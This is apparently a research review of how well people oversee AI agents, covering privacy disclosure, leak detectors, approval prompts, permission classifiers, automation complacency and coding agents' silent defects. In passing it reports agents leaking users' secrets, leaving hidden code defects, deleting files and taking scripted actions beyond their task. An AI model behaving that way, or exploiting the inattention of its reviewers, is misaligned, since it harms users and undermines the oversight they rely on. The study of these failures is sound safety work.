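Users of AI agents have to decide whether to give an agent access to their inbox, drive or bank account, and whether it should ask each time. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 people in the United States to imagine they were training a personal assistant. For each item of data, participants chose to always share it, share it but be asked next time, refuse but be asked next time, or never share it. The table shows their answers for data that the task needed, with the two kinds of refusal combined.

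| Tool | Always share | Share, but ask next time | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar (for work) | 43.8% | 47.4% | 8.8% |
| Email (for work) | 27.7% | 53.6% | 18.7% |
| Cloud drive (for work) | 22.6% | 64.5% | 12.9% |
| Banking | 24.8% | 50.6% | 24.5% |

Most people would share, but for email, files and banking, only about a quarter of the answers allowed this without the agent asking again. If the only question were "Would you share your email with an agent?", about 81% would agree and the results would miss that distinction. The result fits the idea that autonomy makes people more cautious, but each participant chose among the options, so it does not show what someone would do if the agent never asked.

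Willingness to disclose depended strongly on how sensitive the item was. People withheld their social security number in 46% of cases where the task needed it, and their child's name in 65%. For meeting details, 98% of decisions matched what the task required. Wu and colleagues point out that a made-up value could sometimes replace an item such as the child's name, so not every refusal withholds something the agent needs.

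People were worse at spotting requests for information the task did not need, and 97% of participants agreed to share such information at least once. When they believed that an unnecessary item was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. This happened even though the researchers had asked them about privacy beforehand and warned them that the agent might collect too much. An agent that asks before every disclosure therefore gives users a chance to refuse, but they may rely on the agent's judgement of what it needs.

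Participants' general privacy concerns predicted these choices for travel but not for finance. On average, participants chose "always share" for 36% of travel items, but those who named travel as a privacy concern chose it for only 20%. For finance, both figures were about 22%.

If people who worry about privacy avoid autonomous agents, the remaining users will seem more open even if autonomy doesn't affect what anyone shares. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks, from recipe searches to personal finance, with each person rating nine. Privacy concern differed a lot between areas of life, but after controlling for other factors, it did not predict how much automation people wanted. People tended to want more automation when they had greater trust, had already used AI for the task or expected savings, and less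 when they feared losing personal fulfilment.

That is some evidence against a strong selection effect, but it is not conclusive, because the analysis held trust constant and worries about privacy may work partly by lowering trust. Privacy worries and trust had a correlation of −0.55 in the Chinese survey. Participants in Wheeler and colleagues' study often wrote that they wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept some involvement or the final say.

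Few people are willing yet to let AI make payment decisions for them. IT-Online reports a Gartner survey of 322 American consumers in January 2026, in which 31% would let AI narrow their choice of household supplies, but no more than 11% would let it make the purchase decision in any category. In a global survey by EY (2026), 10% said they had used AI agents to buy products, and 11% said they let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks without intervention. Averages for the whole public may therefore mainly describe people who do not use such agents.

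### Why the signs differ

The results look less contradictory once one sets out what each study compared.

| Study | What differed | Effect on stated disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and Mazhar | How autonomous respondents thought AI was | More disclosure with higher perceived autonomy |
| Rohden and colleagues, clothes shop | A kiosk or a robot, with the robot seen as more autonomous | More disclosure to the robot |
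| Rohden and colleagues, wine shop | An app or a robot, seen as equally autonomous | Less disclosure to the robot |
| Ivchenko | A web form or a service agent, human or AI | Less disclosure to the agent |
| Guo and colleagues | A human sender, or an AI that sends automatically | No clear overall change, but less acceptance of identifying details |

The positive correlations come from asking people how autonomous a system seems. Those ratings probably reflect admiration for the system as well as its independence, since people who are impressed by AI tend to credit it with both ability and independence. An experiment that varies what the agent may do, as Zhang and colleagues did with 450 people, can hold its apparent ability fixed. The clothes-shop experiment is the only one here in which changing the machine raised both perceived autonomy and disclosure, but the machines differed in so many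 ways that it provides little evidence about autonomy alone.

The setting also matters. A chatbot in early 2025 mostly returned text to the person who typed, and a shop robot recommended clothes or wine. Neither could forward a hospital letter to a colleague. If the danger of autonomy lies in what an agent does with data afterwards, studies that include this should find more caution than studies that leave it out. Guo and colleagues' results fit that expectation, as does Wu and colleagues' finding that many participants would share an item but wanted the agent to ask again.

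The questions also differ in how specific they are. Niu and Mazhar's respondents agreed or disagreed with broad statements about sharing "sensitive data", while Guo and colleagues' participants read the actual message. A broad question can show that people are more or less open in general, but it cannot show that they have shifted from sharing one kind of information to another.

These studies all concern personal context, and none measured how fully people would state a task's goal and limits. A finding that people would share more with an autonomous agent therefore does not mean that they would instruct it better.

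### What people say and what they do

What people say they would disclose can differ from what they do disclose. Niu and Mazhar recommend measuring actual disclosure, and Guo and colleagues note that judging ready-made messages may not reflect how people behave in a live exchange. A comparison between agents can still be valid if this gap is the same at each level of autonomy. For example, if people share 20 percentage points more than they say they would with both a more and a less autonomous agent, the difference between the two agents stays the same.

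The gap between survey answers and actual behavior becomes a problem if it changes with autonomy, which seems likely. The main attraction of an autonomous agent is the time it saves, but someone who reads about an imaginary agent saves no time and can still easily imagine a leak. Surveys may therefore make people seem more wary of autonomous agents than they are once they have one.

Products also ask for data differently than researchers do. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study decided about one item at a time, whereas users who connect a calendar share all of it at once. Guo and colleagues cite a 2016 market experiment by Eling and colleagues, in which Android users withdrew consent far more often when apps made detailed requests while running than when apps requested broad permission at installation. Studies that ask about single items may therefore understate how much users of real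 products share.

People can also fail to enforce limits they sincerely hold. Guo and colleagues describe earlier research in which users with a positive view of AI overlooked harmful leaks in messages an agent had drafted for them. Those users might have refused to share the same details if they had been asked in advance.

Behaviour is also an imperfect guide to preferences. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. The software practitioners they studied set firmer limits on sensitive data and privileged access than on routine, low-risk actions, but were often unsure how agents used data behind the scenes. Users can hardly limit uses of data they never see, so logs of granted permissions would make them appear willing to share even if they would have objected had they known.

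## An experiment with one agent at three levels of autonomy

Kiosks and robots differ in many ways besides autonomy, and people who only imagine an agent have little at stake. Zhang and colleagues reduced both problems by having 450 people use the same agent with their own private information, and varied how much it could do without asking. An earlier study by the same group had found that people often fail to notice when an agent reveals too much.

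### The 2024 study

Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, asked 300 Americans to write a message, such as a Slack update to colleagues, based on a fictional user's notes and emails. Each participant then saw an agent's version that leaked something sensitive, such as the user's money troubles. Participants said which of the two versions they preferred. The researchers did not mention privacy until afterwards, when participants rated how harmful each leak would be.

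Participants' own drafts disclosed, on average, 15.7% of the items they later rated as harmful. But 48% of participants preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. If all of that 48% had sent the agent's version, the average would have risen to 55.0%. If only those who strictly preferred it had sent it, the average would have been 38.4%.

Only 28% of participants rejected the agent's draft and gave privacy as a reason. Another 20% chose their own draft mostly because it sounded more like them, so they avoided the leak by accident. A further 21% had written careful drafts but then accepted the agent's leaks, often because they liked how detailed its message was. Almost two-thirds of participants said they would rather review the agent's message than have it sent automatically, which means that many people wanted to do a review they were not very good at.

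The secrets in this study belonged to fictional people, and all participants reviewed the agent's work in the same way. The later experiment used participants' own secrets in a live chat, let some participants edit the agent's messages, and compared three levels of autonomy.

### How the experiment worked

Participants first answered questions about either a weekly work meeting or a family trip. They gave some harmless facts, such as what they had finished that week, and three things they would not want the others in the chat to know. One question was about a weekday plan they would hide from colleagues, and its sample answer was a doctor's or therapist's appointment, similar to the R. Patel entry.

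They met the agent only after that. It spoke for them in a group chat with "Mary" and "Sam", two characters also played by AI. The agent wrote five messages for each participant, and the script gave it many chances to reveal secrets. In the work meeting, for example, Mary asks how things are going outside work, and Sam suggests a workshop the next day.

Zhang and colleagues took their three levels of autonomy from a six-level scale in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which was adapted from a scale for self-driving cars. At the lowest level, "no autonomy", the agent drafted each message and the user could edit it before sending. At the highest, full autonomy, the agent sent every message and the user could only watch. At the middle level, risk-contingent autonomy, the agent sent its messages automatically unless a detector flagged one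 as sensitive, in which case the user could edit it first. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe an agent at this level as doing most tasks alone but relying on the user for "critical determinations", which Zhang and colleagues took to mean possible privacy violations.

The researchers also varied the agent's access to personal data. With full access, it had everything the participant had written, including the three secrets, and its instructions did not tell it to be discreet. With privacy-aware access, it had only what the participant was willing to share. With no access, it had no personal data. The three levels of autonomy and three levels of access made nine groups of 50 people each.

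The detector was OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It first listed facts in the user's profile that the user should not share with this audience, then judged whether the agent's message revealed any of them. It gave the same warnings at all three levels of autonomy, so the levels differed in what the user could do about a warning. Two researchers later checked all 2,250 messages and found leaks in 377. The detector had missed 61 of these and raised only three false alarms.

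### Effects on concern and trust

When the agent had full access, people with risk-contingent agents were 0.79 points less concerned about privacy, on a seven-point scale, than people who approved every message. They also trusted the agent 0.49 points more. If autonomy made no difference, chance would produce effects this large only two or three times in a hundred. They were 0.67 points more willing to use the agent, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. For comparison, participants with a bachelor's degree were 0.69 points more concerned about privacy than those without one.

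Full autonomy had no significant effect on concern, trust or willingness to use, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect. The estimate for concern is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.9 points to a rise of about 0.5. Concern was 0.56 points lower with the risk-contingent agent than with the fully autonomous one, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Trust was nearly 0.6 points higher with the risk-contingent agent, which is harder to attribute to chance.

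These figures are for agents with full access. Adding the interaction terms from Zhang and colleagues' regression gives the effects for the other groups. The table shows differences from people who approved every message and whose agent had the same access.

| What the agent knew | Concern, risk-contingent | Concern, full autonomy | Trust, risk-contingent | Trust, full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
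| Everything, including secrets | −0.79 | −0.23 | +0.49 | −0.09 |
| Only what the user would share | −0.06 | −0.36 | −0.23 | −0.02 |
| Nothing personal | +1.03 | +0.63 | −0.10 | −0.32 |

Risk-contingent autonomy therefore reduced concern only when the agent had personal data it could leak. When the agent had none, people in the risk-contingent group were about one point more concerned than people who approved every message. With 50 people in each group, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

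This changes how to read the paper's main claim that risk-contingent autonomy weakens the effect of data access on concern. Among people who approved every message, those whose agent knew their secrets were 2.07 points more concerned than those whose agent knew nothing personal. With risk-contingent autonomy, the gap was 0.24 points. But more than half of the narrowing came from greater concern among people whose agent had nothing personal to leak.

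Those people cannot have been reacting to the agent's requests for approval, because it never made any. It had no secrets to reveal, and the detector raised no false alarms in their group. According to the paper, every participant with a risk-contingent agent received at least one correct warning, but this can be true only of those whose agent had full access. The others watched the agent send everything by itself, just as people in the full-autonomy groups did.

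The risk-contingent agents in the middle row of the table never stopped either, yet concern did not rise. This does not fit the explanation that people simply dislike an agent speaking for them without approval, even when it knows nothing private. People may have been uneasy about an agent that had to answer personal questions without knowing anything about them, but the experiment did not test this.

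The information the agent had also affected people's concern more than its level of autonomy did. Among people who approved every message, limiting the agent to information they were willing to share reduced concern by 1.39 points, almost twice the reduction from risk-contingent autonomy.

### Why people felt more in control

The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect on concern and trust passed through three other measures: whether people noticed sensitive information in the messages, how useful they found the agent, and how much control they felt they had. To measure perceived control, the researchers asked people to rate their agreement with four statements on a five-point scale and averaged the ratings. One statement was that they could control which personal details the agent revealed.

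With full access, people with risk-contingent agents rated their control 0.48 points higher than people who approved every message (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84). Each extra point of perceived control was associated with 0.48 points less concern and 0.42 points more trust. Multiplying the difference in control by these amounts gives about 0.23 points less concern and 0.20 points more trust through perceived control.

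When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 390 people who had experienced no detector errors, perceived control accounted for only 0.26 points of the fall in concern, and the three measures left another 1.19 points unexplained. The link between perceived control and concern is also only a correlation, like the links between enjoyment, risk and willingness in the shop experiments. Someone who liked the agent for another reason might have reported both more control and less concern.

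The increase in perceived control is surprising because these users had less control. People in the "no autonomy" group could edit all five messages, while people with risk-contingent agents could edit about two, since the detector flagged about two messages per person when the agent had full access.

However, approving every message does not generally make people feel powerless. People who approved every message from an agent that had none of their secrets were the most likely to feel in control, at 86%, and people who watched a fully autonomous agent that had all of their secrets were the least likely, at 42%. Among people who approved every message, giving the agent their secrets lowered perceived control by about two-thirds of a point, and risk-contingent autonomy offset most of that loss.

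Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant approval requests tire people and shift responsibility onto them. Fatigue seems an unlikely explanation here, since participants had only five messages to approve. Approval requests may instead reassure people more when they are rare and come at risky moments, because they then look like a working safeguard.

It is also unclear what people felt in control of. One of the four statements was about control over the information they gave the agent, but they had already given it, and the level of autonomy didn't change it. People answered the four statements so consistently (Cronbach's alpha was 0.95) that the scale probably measures a general feeling of control more than a judgement about particular powers.

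That feeling may be different in real products, where users often choose how much autonomy to give an agent. In this experiment, the researchers chose for them. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, cites earlier evidence that people feel more in control when they start the delegation themselves.

### Whether people noticed the leaks

In the three groups whose agent had full access, every participant's agent revealed at least one of that participant's secrets in its messages. At the end, the researchers asked whether the messages had contained any sensitive information. Of the 150 participants, 94 said yes and 56 (37%) said no, although they had written down the secrets minutes earlier and the detector had flagged most of the leaks.

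| | Risk-contingent | Approval of every message | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed sensitive information | 34 of 50 (68%) | 31 of 50 (62%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| Noticed it and removed at least one item | 28 of 50 (56%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | Could not edit |
| Had at least one leak that the detector missed | 21 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that risk-contingent autonomy helps people identify leaks, but the differences in the first row could easily be due to chance. A chi-square test on the three counts gives a p-value of about 0.58, so differences at least this large would appear more than half the time if autonomy had no effect. The effect on noticing is also not significant in the paper's own mediation model. Risk-contingent autonomy has an estimated advantage of 6 percentage points over approving every message, with a confidence interval from −13 to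 +24. A study would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points.

The second row is closer to the purpose of oversight, which is to stop the leak. People who approved every message did slightly better, though again the difference is too small to mean much. People with risk-contingent agents seem to have done about as well with fewer decisions to make, which would still be useful because it saves them time.

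It also comes with a risk that the percentages don't show. When the detector missed a leak, people who approved every message could still see and edit the message, but a risk-contingent agent sent it without asking. This happened with 24 messages, affecting 21 of the 50 people in that group. Across all three groups, people who had a missed leak trusted the agent 0.58 points less than people for whom the detector caught every leak, so some of them probably realised that something had gone wrong.

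The detector would fail somewhat more often than the sample suggests. Zhang and colleagues replaced 11 participants because the detector had missed a leak and never given them a correct warning. They did so to ensure that everyone with a risk-contingent agent and secrets at stake experienced a real handover, which users of a product are not guaranteed.

Newer models miss fewer leaks, but some raise more false alarms. When the researchers ran the same messages through OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it missed seven of the 377 leaks and raised 106 false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8 missed 19 and raised 27. How often a risk-contingent agent stops therefore depends on its detector, and the agent in the experiment almost never stopped without good reason. People might feel less in control of an agent that often interrupted them unnecessarily.

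The yes-or-no question was a crude measure of noticing. It did not show which secret a person had spotted, or whether they had spotted all of them. Someone might have seen a secret in the chat but answered no because they decided it was harmless after all. But false positives were probably rare, since only 4–6% of people whose agent had none of their secrets said its messages contained sensitive information.

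Even with these limits, the results suggest that how much control people feel they have is a poor guide to how well they oversee an agent. Risk-contingent autonomy clearly made people feel more in control, but there is no good evidence that it helped them catch more leaks. Similarly, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that 36 people working with a coding agent were often highly confident while missing its hidden defects.

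### From feeling in control to sharing more

The experiment's most important limitation for the question of disclosure is that participants wrote down their secrets before they met the agent, so its autonomy could not affect what they shared. The researchers had a good reason for this order, since they needed every group to start with the same kind of information. But the experiment therefore measured how people felt about an agent that already had their data, rather than what they would have chosen to give it.

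The experiment also did not test whether autonomy changes how much task context people share. The agent had a fixed job and could not ask its user questions, and participants had no reason to give it goals or limits. Participants who could approve or edit a message could keep a secret out of the chat, but the researchers did not study whether they also used that chance to explain what they wanted.

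An older set of experiments suggests how greater perceived control might affect disclosure. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2012), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein invited 132 students to fill in a profile for a new campus networking site. They told about half the students that the site would publish their profile, and the others that it would publish a randomly chosen half of the profiles. The random draw made it less likely that anyone would see a student's answers, but it also gave students less control over publication. Students facing the draw answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, while those told that their profile would be published answered 80.8%.

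In another experiment, 134 students answered questions about behaviour such as stealing and drug use. Some read that answering a question gave the researchers permission to publish the answer. Others had to tick a box to give permission, either once for the whole survey or separately for each question. All the students could prevent publication by leaving questions blank. Compared with the group that had no box, the share of answers that students both gave and allowed the researchers to publish was about 25 percentage points higher with a single box and about 36 points higher with a box for each question. Lower privacy concern accounted for part of the increase.

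Control over one step can also distract people from risks at another. In a third experiment, with 200 students, those facing the random draw disclosed less if teaching staff as well as students would see the site. The audience had much less effect on disclosure among those who knew that publication was certain.

If the same pattern holds for AI agents, people could share more personal data with a risk-contingent agent than with one that asks about every message. They might also worry less about what happens to the data beyond the chat, such as how long the provider keeps it. But the comparison is loose, because the students were deciding whether to publish their own answers, whereas an agent's user hands over information first and then has some control over where it goes next.

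A direct test would reverse the order of Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Researchers would first show people the agent and explain when it acts alone, then ask them to choose what it may know about them and record which items they leave out.

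## Laboratory studies of how well people monitor automation

Participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had five short messages to check and no other task. Someone who uses an agent at work may have hundreds of actions to check in a day while doing other work. Psychologists have used simulated cockpits to study people in a similar position since the early 1990s, and researchers have recently begun similar experiments with AI agents.

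### Gauges in a simulated cockpit

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults do three tasks at once on one screen. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks, and supervised a computer that monitored four gauges. In every ten-minute block, 16 faults pushed a gauge's pointer out of position. The computer corrected most of them. When it failed to correct one, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

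For some participants, the computer caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9. The researchers expected people to monitor the computer less closely when its reliability was constant, and the results supported this. After the fourth block, people with the variable computer caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with the constant one caught far fewer. In the last two blocks, the computer stopped correcting faults altogether. People who had worked with the constant computer then improved, but they still did worse than the others.

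When the computer's reliability stayed constant, whether it missed two faults per block or seven made no detectable difference to how well people monitored it. Someone following the rule for when checking is worthwhile would have watched the less reliable computer more closely. With only 24 participants, though, the researchers could easily have overlooked a moderate difference.

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that constant reliability made people substantially worse at detecting failures after about 20 minutes. When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very well with either kind of computer, so the failures were not hard to see. People missed them because they were busy with the joystick and the fuel. The instructions in the 1992 report encouraged this, since the researchers told participants to focus on the two manual tasks while also supervising the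 gauges.

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed complacency to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks shift their attention from the automated one to the ones they have to do by hand. Both experts and novices do this, and practice alone does not stop it. On this account, a complacent user may be attending to another task, without being lazy or having much faith in the machine.

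That matters for AI agents because people use them largely to free up time for other things. A user who approves every action has to look at the agent's window now and then, but may give most of their attention to another window. How well they supervise could then depend as much on what else they are doing as on how much autonomy the agent has.

### Taking over after a failure

Automation can also leave people unprepared to take over. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make or recommend decisions, and then made the system fail. People with lower situation awareness (a poorer grasp of what was going on) took longer to make decisions after the failure. The researchers concluded that people lost awareness mainly because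 they had gone from actively working things out to passively taking in what the system did. People kept more awareness at intermediate levels of automation than at full automation.

Short periods of automation may do little harm. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues alternated ten minutes of manual control with ten minutes of automation. They found no lasting loss of performance when people took over again. Bainbridge's argument about fading skills concerns much longer periods.

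In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They measured the effect with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1.

| Outcome | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

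More automation therefore tended to improve normal performance and worsen performance after a failure. The harm appeared mostly when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. An agent that proposes to move R. Patel to Friday and waits for approval has already selected the action. If the same pattern holds for AI agents, users could still face this harm even when they must approve each action.

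It may not apply to agents. In a reply to a critic, Jamieson and Skraaning discuss the meta-analysis and express reservations about using such data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and that their behaviour is essentially unpredictable. An agent that works across an inbox, a calendar and the web is probably closer to a complex system. The older experiments are therefore more useful for identifying what might go wrong with agents than for estimating how often it will.

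### Programmers and hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues tested oversight of programming, a task that people now routinely give to agents. Each of 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent that edited the file directly. Two of the agent's six solutions were correct. Two had a visible failure, flagged by a failed test and a comment. The other two passed the tests supplied with the task but had a silent defect that broke one of its requirements. The researchers had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions.

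In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose it.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded.

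The researchers also traced how far participants got in each task.

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 (participants fixed two more by other routes) |

In most of the failures, participants did check the agent's work. In 23 tasks, they made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. Nearly all of them would look like attentive supervisors in a log of their activity. Mitchell and colleagues describe similar shortcuts in earlier research, where experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

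Time was a better sign of success. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing during successful tasks (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably separate success from failure.

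More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit Bainbridge's view that a supervisor needs the skills of the job, and they suggest that practice at delegating does not replace those skills.

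The 39% average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. People also leave mistakes in code they write themselves, and no participants did the tasks without an agent or approved its edits one by one, so the experiment cannot show whether autonomy made detection worse.

### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

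Participants did better once they learned of their mistakes. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had turned out. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants were no more likely to make extra checks, but more of their checks tested the right thing, and they interpreted the results better. One participant said that failing a task they had felt sure of made them suspect "a trap" in the later ones. Users of ordinary products seldom get a list of the errors they missed, so they have less chance to improve this way.

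A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects (50%). When a correct solution came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 from only six, so two more fixes in the smaller group would have tripled its rate. The groups also had different tasks at that point, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Overall, participants fixed close to 40% of silent defects both before and after the visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

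The idea that alertness fades after one success is at least consistent with the cockpit experiments, where people stayed alert if the computer had bad spells as well as good ones. If it does fade that quickly, most users of an agent that rarely fails visibly will not be looking for defects. If the agent improved from, say, one visible failure in five tasks to one in fifty, most of the events that make people look harder would disappear, whatever happened to the rate of silent defects.

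### Short prompts and inattention

Before the experiment, the same researchers interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students, about times they had accepted its work without evaluating it carefully. Participants often mentioned short or underspecified prompts as a sign of this. One said, "If I am thinking about it, my prompt is long", and described their other prompts as more like "Can you do this?"

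This is rare evidence linking two outcomes that most studies measure separately. If users write less when they are paying less attention, the user least likely to notice that R. Patel has moved is also the least likely to have written "Leave ten o'clock on Thursday alone." Any software that checks the agent on that user's behalf would then have the least information when its check is most needed.

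The interviews cannot establish how common this is, because the researchers asked people to recall lapses and what accompanied them, and did not compare their actual prompts. Dissanayake and colleagues also warn that a short prompt can describe a simple task efficiently and that a long exchange can be thoughtless. One participant described follow-ups that amounted to "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". Counting words or messages would therefore measure both attention and task context poorly.

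The same participant thought autonomy itself made a difference. When people copied code back and forth between a chatbot and an editor, they had to follow what was happening. With newer agents such as OpenAI's Codex, the participant said, "you ask it one shot and it does it", and "you do not think". Another participant scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked.

Such behaviour was partly deliberate. Participants checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time, or when the AI had done well so far. One said they knew they were doing it and called it a problem of discipline more than awareness. Others realised only afterwards, for example when a cited article turned out not to exist. One of the software practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that following an agent too closely defeats its purpose, because it turns the user into "more of a maintainer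 of AI". Some of this inattention is consistent with the rule for when checking is worth the effort, but the programmers' misplaced confidence suggests that people are not very good at judging when they should check.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

One possible remedy for inattention is to make the agent ask before every action. To test how well this works, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic also gave the commands to the permission classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

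Testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked it 89% of the time. The table shows how often they agreed. Anthropic published the totals and the two cells where they disagreed, and the values in the other cells come from subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
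| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers would have added little as a backup to the classifier, although a person who is worse overall could still help by catching what software misses. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

The table leaves out false alarms, so a check that blocked every command or a user who refused everything would score 100%. The experiment tests whether people and software notice danger, but not whether they let useful work continue.

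Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. The testers' decline reflects approval fatigue, though perhaps not entirely. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have included a larger share of people who had clicked quickly from the start.

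Fatigue also cannot explain why testers did so badly to begin with. Even early on, they approved about five dangerous commands in six.

### Approving everything is not a careful baseline

If users behave like these testers, even those who approve every action supervise poorly, so more autonomy can't make them much less careful. Researchers who found that people with a more autonomous agent catch only 10% of its errors might blame autonomy, when people who approved every action would have caught no more.

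Fatigue can also make checking less worthwhile. In the earlier R. Patel appointment example, with a 1% error rate, a one-minute check saves an average of 1.02 minutes if the user catches 17% of errors, but only 0.3 minutes if the user catches 5%. After 50 trivial prompts, a user could be so tired that reading the one that matters is hardly worthwhile.

Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to act without asking, in some cases because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Users may therefore abandon low autonomy for the other extreme because of the effort it demands.

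In 31 reports, the problem was a prompt that gave the user too little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script it starts may contain anything. Paying more attention to such a prompt would not help much. These reports cannot be used to measure how often approval fails, since people presumably file a report only after something has gone wrong.

### Did the testers have a reason to care?

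The main objection to Anthropic's experiment is that the testers had little at stake. They worked in an environment made for the study, not on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder were deleted. They also had little context of their own. Someone who knows that a folder holds the only copy of their thesis will probably react differently to a command that deletes it.

This makes 13.6% a doubtful estimate of how often people refuse dangerous commands on their own computers. I expect they refuse more often, but it is hard to say how much more.

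Other features of the experiment probably made testers more careful than ordinary users. They were professional testers who knew someone was evaluating them, and they could recognise the commands as dangerous without private knowledge. Real users of Claude Code also approve nearly all the prompts they see, though most are presumably harmless.

The objection is weaker against the decline during a session, because the stakes were as low at the first prompt as at the fiftieth, and stronger against the comparison with the classifier. The experiment tested mistakes that the user is no better placed to catch, such as a command that would wipe a database, which looks dangerous to anyone who can read it. Users have an advantage with a mistake like moving R. Patel to Friday, which looks wrong only to someone who knows who R. Patel is. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published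 the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default.

### A simulated day with an assistant

People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through 18 scripted actions involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond those tasks.

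One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. People in a third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action (34 people) | Model chose what to ask about (44 people) | Wrote their own rules (35 people) |
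|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

In Yan's study, people who had to approve each action blocked almost 60% of the excessive ones, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. The stakes were imaginary in both experiments, so they cannot explain the difference. Yan's participants saw far fewer prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of the prompts involved an excessive action. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones. Yan's participants also knew what the agent was supposed to be doing, so they could judge each action against that.

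Refusal rates depend on more than attention, however. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Many who allowed the call may have read the prompt and agreed with it.

The first two groups differed in how much autonomy the agent had, with the more autonomous agent showing 10 prompts instead of 18. People who saw fewer prompts spent longer on each one, about 12 seconds instead of 8, but blocked slightly fewer excessive actions. That difference, about six points, is well within the study's margin of error. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so fewer prompts could still help in a long session. The result suggests that a more autonomous agent need not weaken oversight if it reliably stops at the right actions, as the agent in this study was designed to do.

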